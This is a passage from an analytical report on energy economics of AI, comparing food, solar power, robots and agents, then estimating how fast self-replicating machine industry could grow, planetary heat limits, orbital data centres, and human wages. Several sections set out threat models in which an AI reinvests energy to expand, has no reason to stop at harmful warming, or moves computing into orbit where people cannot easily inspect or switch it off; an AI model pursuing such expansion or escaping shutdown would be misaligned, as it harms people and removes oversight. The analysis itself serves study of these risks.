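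This changes the earlier comparison of a worker and a robot doing the same eight-hour handling job. The worker used 2 kWh of food, which takes 12 to 26 kWh of primary energy to supply, at 6 to 13 units per unit of food energy. The robot used 8.5 kWh of electricity in the middle case, which would take about 22 kWh of primary energy at the 39.5% average efficiency of US power stations in 2016 (own calculations). The two therefore use roughly equal amounts of primary energy. People who farm by hand and cook simple food use far less fuel than Americans do.

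### Robots and agents per hectare

After grid and storage losses, the Illinois hectare supplies about 1,900 kWh a day. The table divides that by the earlier estimates of energy use for robots and agent sessions, so the low column uses the highest estimates (own calculations).

| Supported by one hectare of solar panels | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots running day and night | 40 | 150 | 285 |
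| Eight-hour handling jobs completed per day | 61 | 220 | 860 |
| AI agent sessions per day | 1,600 | 3,200 | 46,000 |

The 28 people fed by the same land could do at most 28 handling jobs a day, and fewer if some of them are children or retired. The robots do about eight times as many in the middle case and about twice as many in the low case. The middle-case advantage is far smaller than the 110-fold advantage in mechanical work because humanoids use much of their electricity for computing and electronics, and the middle case assumes they work at half a person's speed.

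Agents have a larger advantage on office work. If every session succeeded and replaced one person's working day, 3,200 sessions would do the work of more than 100 times as many people as the maize could feed.

### What plants do without a factory

The comparison leaves out that plants build, reproduce and repair themselves. Clamons calls sugar cane and sugar beets "autonomous, self-replicating, solar-powered biofactories". A maize kernel grows into a plant with hundreds of new kernels in about four months, using soil, water, fertiliser and air. As it grows, strong light damages D1, a protein that leaves need for photosynthesis, and the plant keeps replacing it.

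Solar panels require mines, purified silicon, glass and factories, and they eventually have to be replaced. A study by the environmental group Clean Wisconsin, reported in WPR's *Researchers say solar would boost Wisconsin's energy output more than ethanol*, estimated that the energy needed for production offsets 12% of solar power's output, compared with 80% for maize ethanol. Subtracting 12% from the 88 kilowatts leaves 77 (own calculation). The harder problem is that somebody has to build and run the factories.

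Plants also store energy well. The hectare's maize holds about 46 MWh and keeps for a year or more in a dry silo. Storing that much energy at 0.19 kWh per kilogram would take 240 tonnes of robot batteries (own calculation). Panels produce nothing at night and much less in an Illinois winter, so a solar-powered factory needs batteries, a grid connection or many spare panels. The 10% allowed for grid and storage losses would probably be too low for a site that had to run through the winter without a grid connection.

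But plants need fertile land. Clamons explains that water and nutrients usually limit their growth more than light does, so sunny deserts grow very little. Panels work in deserts and on roofs, and they can share fields with some crops that grow better in partial shade. Plant scientists may narrow the gap. Zhu and colleagues thought that better photosynthesis, for example by arranging leaves to spread light more evenly, could more than double the potential yield of major crops.

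### Food made with electricity

People could also get food from solar electricity without growing crops. In the main route that Leger and colleagues studied, electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and bacteria use the hydrogen to grow on carbon dioxide captured from the air. A factory then dries the bacteria for animal feed or extracts their protein for people. The extraction removes nucleic acids, which can cause gout in people who eat too much of them.

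The efficiency of the human food route is the product of four steps. Making hydrogen keeps 70% of the electricity's energy, the bacteria store 32% of the hydrogen's energy, and the protein holds about 55% of the energy in the bacteria. About a third of the total electricity goes to other work, such as capturing carbon dioxide and running the equipment, which leaves about 66.5% for hydrogen:

0.70 × 0.32 × 0.55 × 0.665 ≈ 8%.

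The Illinois hectare would therefore produce about 7.2 kilowatts of food energy this way, 1.4 times as much as maize (own calculation). Even if people could live on protein alone, the electric chain would deliver about 80 times as much mechanical work as the food chain.

The route has a much larger advantage for protein. Where sunlight provides 2,000 kWh per square metre a year, Leger and colleagues estimate that one hectare could meet the protein needs of more than 500 people, compared with 40 for soybeans. The advantage over meat could be even larger, since microbial protein takes 10 to 100 times less land than livestock, according to the review *Microbial Proteins*. These estimates use laboratory growth rates and leave out the energy needed to build the facilities. Leger and colleagues put the cost at $4 to $5 per kilogram of protein, about the price of pea protein but several times that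 of soybean meal. A food supply based on this route would also need the same panels and factories as the machines.

### The land ratio

US farmers already grow maize for ethanol on about 12 million hectares. Sturchio and colleagues calculate that one hectare of solar panels produces as much energy as 31 hectares of this maize. They don't count the animal feed left over from making ethanol, and this omission favours solar. But they also treat a unit of ethanol as equal to a unit of electricity, which favours ethanol because a car engine wastes far more of its energy than an electric motor does.

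On the central estimate, growing one kilowatt-hour of food energy as maize in central Illinois means giving up about 17 kWh of electricity, because the same land could produce 88 kilowatts of electricity but grows only 5.2 kilowatts of food energy. The ratio falls to about 14 with less efficient solar farms and rises to 24 with the US median for fixed panels. With soybeans instead of maize, it would be 26 (own calculations). The ratio matters for wages if people and machines ever compete for the same land.

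## How fast and how far could machines expand?

An AI trying to expand could use a solar farm's electricity to make more solar panels, instead of selling it or running robots and chips on it, and then use the new panels to make still more. At first, the speed of expansion would depend on how quickly panels return the energy used to make them. After enough doublings, it would depend on how much heat the Earth can shed.

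### Growth from reinvested energy

The energy payback time, τ, is how long an energy source must run to return the energy spent on making it. If the owner puts a share *f* of the output into building more of the same source, its power *P* grows at the rate

dP/dt = (f/τ) × P.

This works like compound interest, and the power doubles every

τ ln 2 / f ≈ 0.69 τ / f.

Published payback times vary. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, estimated how fast automated industry could grow. In the LessWrong comments on the note, one reader cited studies that put the payback time at one to four years for solar panels and about half a year for a Brazilian wind farm. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives a payback time of 1.6 years. The table shows the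 doubling time for each (own calculations).

| Energy payback time | All output reinvested | Half reinvested | A fifth reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years (wind) | 4 months | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 1 year (solar, low) | 8 months | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.6 years (solar, Binder) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 4 years (solar, high) | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 14 years |

The reader who cited these studies concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. But with a one-year payback, the minimum is about eight months, because new panels start contributing before the year is over. The last column is closest to today's economies, which consume about 80% of what they produce.

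The machines that use the power also take energy to make. A robot that took energy *E* to make and draws power *p* adds *E/p* to the payback time. If a 59-kilogram humanoid took 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and draws 350 watts, it would take 195 days to use as much energy as went into making it. Adding that to 1.6 years for the panels gives a payback time of 2.1 years and a doubling time of 1.5 years (own calculation).

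Counting chips, factories and mines in the same way requires data on a whole economy. Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and AI replaced every worker but that no other technology changed, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it spent all its output on building more of itself. He then made the assumptions less favorable to growth, one at a time. The doubling times below come from his growth rates for factories that run around the clock except for realistic downtime.

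| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer ores, and fossil fuels that need replacing | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots and data centres make up about 2% of the output of this fast-growing economy. Most of the rest is construction, machinery, metals and vehicles. If robot bodies and computing cost ten times as much as he assumed, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 11 months to 18 months.

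Energy matters more. Binder found that in a version that runs entirely on solar panels, power generation takes far longer to pay for itself than any other industry. The panels alone would limit the economy to doubling every 1.1 years, and including everything else raises the doubling time to 1.4 years. An economy that burned fossil fuels could grow faster for a while, but building four times today's stock of machines and buildings would use up most of the remaining oil.

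### From a year to weeks

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar starting speed by simpler methods. US manufacturing produces about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it could replace them in about two years. They thought good AI management could cut this to a year or less. They also considered a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year, which would earn back its price in five months. The need to build new factories quickly lengthens this to one or two years, and saving the pay of human managers and designers shortens it to about one. Both methods rely on today's prices, which full automation would change greatly.

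In one forecast, machines expand in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers and raise physical output about tenfold, through better individual work, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs. Robots would then take over the physical work, and their number would double about once a year at first. As factories gained experience, robots would become cheaper and the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build things and double in number in days or weeks.

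They based that final speed on biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But a fly can't rebuild an economy, and engineers might do better than evolution. One author accepted in the comments that it was wrong to call the biological figures an upper bound.

Binder instead tried to work out the fastest possible expansion from engineering. In the fourth part of his series, he designed a solar power system, on paper and with an AI model's help, to generate as much energy as was used to make it as soon as possible. Most of the material in an ordinary panel is there to help it survive decades outdoors. His panel is a thin plastic film meant to last one year, and it weighs about 100 grams per square metre. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about 10 days.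 Including the energy and time needed to build the factories, the system would double every 16 days. Even with long transport delays at every step, doubling would take less than about a month.

Nobody has built such a system, and it needs a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at scale. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the cells use, would run out at about 100 terawatts, five times the power people use now. The estimate also covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could slow growth more because they need longer supply chains. He estimates that the whole economy could double every four to eight months using better versions of methods that industry already has.

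An AI that started with one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would need about 14 doublings to match the power humanity uses. That would take 14 years at one doubling a year, but seven and a half months at one every 16 days (own calculation), which would leave people far less time to respond.

### Grids, chips and permits

Critics of these estimates doubt that factories could be built fast enough. Many take one to two years to build, and a machine can't help to build others until it is in use. In Binder's model, the automated economy would double every 17 months instead of every 11 if buildings took two years to become useful. But Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and robots could work through the night.

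Raw materials would slow growth less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1% of US output. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment, because companies would have turned to poorer ores. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and iron and aluminium are plentiful.

Chips may be a more serious obstacle. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the first part of the series, noted that many people expect slow growth in chip production to hold back everything else. The reply was that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so they matter less once the economy is set up to grow. This doesn't cover the years before then, and the present economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates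 that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI became able to do all human work, and another two to double again.

People also slow construction on purpose. Projects seeking to connect to PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, waited more than three years on average for a connection agreement, according to TD Economics' *US AI Buildout*. That is about twice as long as an all-solar economy would need to double. Permits were the reason for 29% of requests to change deadlines for projects already under construction. At present, then, paperwork and politics limit the growth of AI's power supply more than energy payback does.

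Binder replies that regulation would delay growth without stopping it, because if one US state or country banned automated factories, another would welcome them. He may be right about the incentives, but his calculations can't show what governments will do. A reader who reposted an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is.

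Permits and grid queues protect people only while AI systems need permission to build. If an AI no longer needed permission, energy payback times and construction delays would still limit its expansion to roughly one doubling a year with present technology.

### Machines that copy themselves

Davidson and Hadshar's final stage would need machines far smaller than today's robots. Living cells already work at that scale, and Cannell argues that they rearrange matter using close to the minimum energy that physics allows. If so, artificial replicators could not do the same job with much less energy.

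The physicist Jeremy England looked for that minimum. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower limit on the heat that a self-copying system must release. In simplified form, it is

Q/T + ΔS ≥ k ln(g/δ).

Here *Q* is the heat released per copy, *T* the temperature, ΔS the change in internal entropy when raw material becomes a copy, *g* the rate of copying and δ the rate at which copies break back down into raw material. A replicator must release more heat if it copies itself faster, is more orderly or lasts longer.

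If copying were 10²⁰ times as fast as falling apart and the entropy change were zero, the minimum heat released per copy would be only 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about what two ATP molecules provide (own calculation). The minimum is much higher for a bacterium, because a whole cell is far less likely to turn back into food. England told Food Processing that the heat a dividing bacterium actually releases is "roughly on the same scale" as its minimum (*Beware of the speed of E. coli replication*).

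That supports Cannell, but physicists dispute what the limit means. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that there can be no universal link between the heat a replicator gives off and how fast it replicates. Even if Cannell is right, a machine that used as much energy per copy as a cell could grow faster by collecting more energy, and solar farms already collect 17 times as much per hectare as maize.

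Heat becomes a firmer limit when replicators are numerous enough to warm the planet. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, studied an extreme case in which tiny machines turn all living matter into copies of themselves. He calculated the shortest time this could take without heating the Earth beyond a chosen temperature:

1. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, his estimate for foreseeable designs, converting them releases 5 × 10²³ joules.
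2. A warmer planet radiates more heat. With 4°C of warming, it could shed about 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now, roughly 500 times the power people use.
3. Dividing the energy by the power gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Faster conversion would make the planet hotter. The last doubling would take about four months at an average temperature of 27°C, and about 12 days at the boiling point of water. These estimates leave out the greenhouse effect and depend on the 100-megajoule figure. Machines that used a tenth as much energy could work ten times as fast. The theoretical minimum is about a thousand times lower, but Freitas knew of no design that came near it.

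This limit gives people a warning, which is useful only if they have some defence ready. Machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds would already be warming the planet to 27°C after converting only 0.001% of living matter. The extra heat would be about 100 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the imbalance of roughly 1 watt that scientists already measure from climate change (own calculation).

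### The Earth's heat budget

Ordinary industry would run into the same limit, because almost all the energy it uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts (20 terawatts), or about 1/6,000 of that amount.

The radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small increase in heat raises the temperature by

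ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (ΔP/P).

Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin. Warming it by 1°C therefore takes 1.6% more heat, or about 1,900 terawatts, 95 times what people use now. That calculation leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Using the usual central estimate of 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which includes them, about 640 terawatts, or 32 times present use, would warm the Earth by 1°C (own calculations).

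The physicist Tom Murphy (2022) extended the calculation much further in *Limits to economic growth*. He assumed that energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, close to its historical rate, which multiplies it by ten each century. Waste heat would then match the heat from sunlight in about 400 years, and soon afterwards the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water. The table adds the timing for an economy that doubles every year (own calculations, using Murphy's formula for the last row).

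| Stage | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C of warming, with feedbacks | 32 times | 5 | 150 | 5 |
| 1°C of warming, without feedbacks | 95 times | 6.6 | 200 | 7 |
| Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 6,000 times | 12.6 | 380 | 13 |
| Average surface temperature of 100°C | 13,000 times | 13.7 | 410 | 14 |

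Murphy meant this to show how absurd endless growth is, and he expects energy use to stop growing long before heat becomes a problem. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam asked the same question about any planet with a technological civilisation, and found that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

Murphy also argues that greater efficiency can't keep an economy growing forever on a fixed supply of energy. Electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the best possible. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute between natural scientists who make this kind of argument and economists who expect substitution and higher productivity to get around scarcity. Computing has more room for improvement than motors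 or lamps. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that chips could become 310 times as efficient as Rubin, which would let an AI double its computing eight more times without using more power.

The energy source also matters, because fusion, fission and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A 40% efficient power station releases 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat the electricity becomes when used. Burning fossil fuels also emits carbon dioxide, which traps far more heat than the burning releases.

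A solar panel adds heat to the planet only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Most of the sunlight that hits it would have warmed the ground anyway, and the electricity it makes also turns into heat after running a motor or a chip. Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight, while a panel reflects 10% and turns 20% into electricity. For every 100 units of sunlight, the panel then makes 20 units of electricity and adds 25 units of heat. On dark ground that also reflects 10%, it adds none (own calculations).

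Land limits solar power. By Binder's figures, his thin panels could produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, leaving no room for farms or forests. That is 300 times present energy use, or a little over eight doublings (own calculation).

Neither limit protects people much, because both would harm people before stopping the machines. A few degrees of warming would damage harvests and make some regions dangerously hot, while computer chips normally run at temperatures that would kill a person. The machines would have little reason of their own to stop growing at 1°C of warming, or even 10°C, so people would need some way to make them stop.

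### Computing in orbit

Putting the machines in space would avoid the heat budget, because their waste heat would never reach the ground. Several companies are planning data centres in orbit. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which aims to run its AI chips on solar-powered satellites, beginning with two test satellites by early 2027. The start-up Starcloud put an H100 chip into orbit the same month, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

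Cooling is harder in space than it sounds, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface of area *A* radiates at temperature *T*:

P = εσAT⁴

The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, and ε is the emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates, here taken as 0.9. The table shows how large a flat radiator has to be if both sides face empty space (own calculations). Sunlight or heat from the Earth would make it less effective.

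| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Area per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 27°C | 830 W | 1,200 m² |
| 60°C | 1,260 W | 800 m² |
| 80°C | 1,580 W | 630 m² |

The solar panels would need more area than the radiators. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that are 20% efficient need about 3,700 square metres per megawatt. In an orbit with constant sunlight, each square metre of panel would produce about 30 times as much power, averaged over the year, as a square metre of the Illinois solar farm (own calculations).

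For now, launch capacity and money limit orbital computing far more than physics does. If panels and radiators weighed 5 kilograms per square metre, an orbital version of Meta's 1.7-gigawatt data centre would need about 38,000 tonnes of them, not counting the chips. That is around 90 times the mass of the International Space Station. A million satellites of 100 kilowatts each would provide 100 gigawatts, half a percent of the power people use today (own calculations).

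Moving computers into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, which is good for people. But it would also remove the heat limit on an AI's growth and make it harder for people on the ground to inspect or switch off the machines.

### The Sun's output

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly three billion times what the Earth absorbs. Energy use would have to double 44 times from its present level to match the Sun's output (own calculation). At 2.3% growth a year, that would take about 1,300 years, as Murphy also found, but an economy that doubled its energy use every year would get there in 44 years.

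*Eternity in Six Hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013), a paper about whether a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, describes how machines might mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would power more mining, which would supply material for more collectors. In the paper's model, this takes the planet apart in about 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four. Pulling all of Mercury's material away from its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 78 minutes (own calculation).

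The plan doesn't violate known physics, but it assumes automated mining and manufacturing far beyond anything that exists. The 31-year estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor because it depends on guesses, such as how long it takes to turn rock into a working collector.

*On Eating the Sun*, a LessWrong essay, argues that advanced AI will probably turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years, either because rival AIs compete for resources or because a single AI wants to develop technology quickly. A computer's maximum speed depends on the energy in its mass, and almost all the mass near the Earth is in the Sun. If reversible computing works well enough, a machine could use that mass without burning much of it as fuel. The argument concerns motives and distant technology, and no experiment or engineering design supports it.

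At this scale, the physical limit on expansion is far too high to protect anyone on Earth. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and a full shell of collectors around the Sun would block that light unless the builders left a gap. Whether they left one would depend on their goals and how much they valued that light.

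## Would people keep a lasting economic advantage?

If physics allows machines to far outnumber people, people's bargaining power depends partly on whether anyone still has a reason to pay them. Economists usually cite comparative advantage as that reason. Even a far better producer has limited time, so it may gain by paying people for some work while it does something more valuable.

### One AI and one person

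Suppose a company runs one AI server around the clock and employs one person for eight hours a day. Both can design and inspect machine parts. The company can sell every design it makes for $100, and it needs eight inspections a day.

| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour | Designs given up per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Person | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The server is a hundred times faster than the person at designing and ten times faster at inspecting. Eight inspections would take the server 48 minutes, in which it could have made $800 worth of designs. The same inspections would take the person the whole day, in which the person could have done $80 worth of design work, less than one full design. The company therefore does better if the person inspects, and it could pay them up to $800 a day without losing money (own calculation). The $800 and the $80 are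 opportunity costs, the value of the best alternative use of each producer's time.

The high pay comes from the shortage of servers. If any company could rent as many as it liked for $50 an hour, competition would push the price of a design down towards the $5 of server time it takes to make. Eight inspections would take $40 of server time, so nobody would pay a person more than $40 a day for them. If servers cost $10 an hour, nobody would pay more than $8 a day. The person would still have a comparative advantage in inspections, since designing would earn them only a tenth as much, but $8 might not buy their food.

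### Smith's case for good jobs

Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, grants that AI may become better than people at every task. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. Using the AI as the engineer and the person as the doctor yields $2,200, so the person gets the doctor's job despite producing a fifth as much value at it as the AI would.

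Critics often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap computing will get. He answers that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so AI's opportunity cost keeps rising. He writes that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich customers would happily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor. He also expects chips to stay scarce for reasons mostly unrelated to energy, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed.

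Supply figures give his view some support for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models. Because agents can work 168 hours a week, they could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees (own calculation), compared with more than three billion workers worldwide. With efficient open models, though, the same memory could run billions of agents.

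Less encouragingly, Epoch AI also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that takes $100 of AI time this year would take about 60 cents' worth in two years (own calculation). Workers compete with the cheapest system that can do their job, so Smith's argument holds only if demand for AI grows fast enough to offset such falls.

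His doctor example also assumes that there is always more engineering work worth $2,000 than the chips can handle. Once companies had enough chips to do all of it, the next best use of the computing power might produce only $700. Adding the human doctor's $200 gives $900, less than the $1,000 the AI would produce by seeing the patient itself (own calculation). The human doctor would lose the job, and might get it back years later if demand for AI rose again. Smith worries about such swings because medical schools could decline in the meantime.

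In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman replies that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold in conditions far from those it was built for. One assumption is that working with someone takes no effort. If the server in the first example needed six minutes to explain and check each inspection, it could do the inspection itself in the same time, and hiring the person would save nothing.

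Smith warns that energy is the weak point, because the owners of AI might bid up its price until people could no longer afford fuel or food. As a mild precedent, he cites farm companies that use most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short. He expects governments to prevent anything worse, and in his 2026 introduction he recommends laws to keep data centres from using too much energy and land. He also assumes that people will own the AI systems and receive their profits.

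### Pay tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo worked out where wages would settle if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't have to.

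People can't specialise in bottleneck work and leave the rest to AI, because their numbers are limited and the economy would soon need more of that work than they could do. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, and computing power sets the price of all of it, as the rented servers did in the inspection example. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes

output = A × (computing power + computing needed to replace all workers),

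where A is the output that one unit of computing power produces. A worker's wage is A times the computing power needed to replace that worker. It stops growing once technology settles down, while output keeps rising with the number of chips. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their pay can't exceed what automating it would cost.

Restrepo estimates that the human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and suggests that the world's computing power might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even at the top of the brain's range, everyone's combined wages would then be less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income (own calculation).

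Current prices give a rough idea of what such a wage might be. At the 19 to 75 Wh of electricity per dollar that Couch and Zeinali's team found, Hausfather's 600-Wh agent session costs about $8 to $32. If the session really replaced a seven-hour job, the worker's time would be worth about $1 to $4.50 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage. GPT-6 Astra did physics calculations that might take an expert a day for under $3, which would put the expert's time at less than 40 cents an hour (own calculations). People still earn far more than this because AI can't yet do most jobs from start to finish.

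A low wage in today's dollars need not mean poverty, because AI would also make goods cheaper. Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AI, though some would lose, because people could always set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they produce now. This argument holds only if they can still get the land, energy and materials they need, and he accepts that it fails when AI competes for them.

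Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, argue that scarce materials such as rare earths could still limit growth, and that Restrepo's result holds only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They think the gains to workers are much less certain than he suggests, partly because the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to stop paying people what their work is worth. They also doubt his view that enough computing could replace the human touch, since nobody would value a sport in the same way without human athletes. A paper from Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute, *what will remain for people to do*, also predicts that some paid work will survive because customers prefer people.

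Thompson and colleagues also expect a slow transition. They cite a study of computer vision that found employers would save money by using people for decades, even if automation became 50% cheaper every year. Language-model prices have fallen much faster, by 13-fold a year, so the study may be a poor guide to office work.

### Wages and scarce land

Matthew Barnett brings land and energy into the calculation in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He starts with a standard formula for an economy's output,

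Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ,

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital (machines and buildings) and *A* is technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ.

If *a* and *b* add up to 1, doubling both workers and machines leaves wages unchanged. If they add up to less than 1, because the economy also needs land that nobody can make more of, wages fall.

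Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3, and AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000. If capital stayed the same, wages would fall to 6% of their old level. If capital also grew 1,000-fold, wages would still halve unless technology improved, and it would have to at least double productivity to keep them from falling (own calculations).

Barnett thinks technology could keep wages rising for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which he considers physically impossible. Once technology stopped improving, adding more workers would push wages down to what the cheapest worker needs to survive, which for AI is the energy it runs on. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

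Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out. It implies that both sides gain from trading, but places no minimum on a person's share.

The economist Philip Trammell is less sure that wages would fall. He shows that even if machines could replace people perfectly, wages would reliably fall only if crowding made everyone less productive, for example by leaving less land for each worker. He considers this a weak force at the economy's present size, because owners of land and other natural resources receive a small share of income today. Wages could also fall, he says, if investors moved their money out of tools that help people and into machines that work alone. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly his own. They differ mainly in how likely they think those conditions are.

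The forum post *wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI could use every machine more productively than people could, it would outbid them for all the machines, leaving people with only what they could earn with their bare hands. One commenter replied that the Amish already live well in an economy of their own. But the Amish own farmland, and a community that rented its land would have to outbid AI for it.

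### Does a person's work pay for their food?

The energy figures can give a rough estimate of when people would lose that bidding. A body that uses 100 watts needs 2.4 kWh of food a day, or 0.3 kWh for each of eight working hours. Since a field of solar panels yields about 17 times the energy of a field of maize, the food for an hour of work displaces

0.3 × 17 = 5.1 kWh of electricity.

Feeding a person is a better use of land than solar panels only if a machine needs more than 5.1 kWh to do what the person does in an hour. The table compares this threshold with the earlier figures for agents and robots (own calculations).

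| Machine | Electricity per hour of human work | Times below 5.1 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Couch's agent session, 41 Wh for a seven-hour job | 0.006 kWh | 870 |
| GLM 5.2 on software tasks, per success | 0.03 kWh | 160 |
| Hausfather's session, 600 Wh for a seven-hour job | 0.09 kWh | 60 |
| GLM 5.2 on health-care tasks, per success | 0.15 kWh | 35 |
| Warehouse robot, low case | 0.3 kWh | 19 |
| Warehouse robot, middle case | 1.1 kWh | 5 |
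| Warehouse robot, high case | 3.9 kWh | 1.3 |

Every machine in the table uses less than the threshold. For office work the gap is so large that Hausfather's agent could fail 58 times before succeeding and still use less electricity than the land could have produced. Cannell's expectation that people would stay useful as "general purpose robots" fits the evidence best in physical work, where an inefficient humanoid robot with its own data-centre chip comes close to the threshold.

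Changing the assumptions about food moves the threshold too (own calculations).

| Assumption | Food per working hour | Electricity given up per kWh of food | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.30 kWh | 17 kWh | 5.1 kWh |
| Less efficient solar farm | 0.30 kWh | 14 kWh | 4.2 kWh |
| Bacteria grown with electricity instead of maize | 0.30 kWh | 12 kWh | 3.7 kWh |
| Warehouse worker who eats 3.6 kWh a day | 0.45 kWh | 17 kWh | 7.7 kWh |
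| A third of the maize goes to waste | 0.46 kWh | 17 kWh | 7.8 kWh |
| 2,080 working hours a year, with one dependant to feed | 0.84 kWh | 17 kWh | 14 kWh |
| Present US diet, at 5.4 people per hectare | – | – | 49 kWh |

Most realistic changes, such as a better diet, a house or a child, would increase the energy a person needs and so raise the threshold. It drops below the least efficient robot's 3.9 kWh only if people eat food made by bacteria. Better chips and motors would lower the machines' energy use, but people can't become much more efficient at using food.

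But the calculation treats land as the only scarce resource, which it isn't yet. Panels, batteries and chips cost far more than the land they sit on, and machines could put panels in deserts for a long time before they needed to compete for farmland. For now, whether a person is worth hiring depends much more on the price of chips than on the price of land.

### What happened to horses

Farmers have already replaced working animals that ate crops with machines that didn't. According to an essay by Olmstead and Rhode in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, about 27% of the cropland that Americans harvested in 1910 grew feed for 24 million horses and mules. The number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). An adult farm horse needed about three acres (1.2 hectares) of crops a year, and by 1960 tractors did almost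 all the pulling. The land figures below come from Olmstead and Rhode's *Cropland-acreage harvested and indexes of cropland use and production per acre*, and the percentages of land are this report's calculations.

| Year | Cropland growing horse and mule feed | Share of harvested cropland | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 88 million acres | 27% | – |
| 1920 | 90 million acres | 25% | 11% |
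| 1930 | 65 million acres | 18% | 40% |
| 1940 | 43 million acres | 13% | 65% |
| 1950 | 19 million acres | 6% | 88% |
| 1960 | 5 million acres | 2% | 97% |

Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and much of the old horse pasture went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

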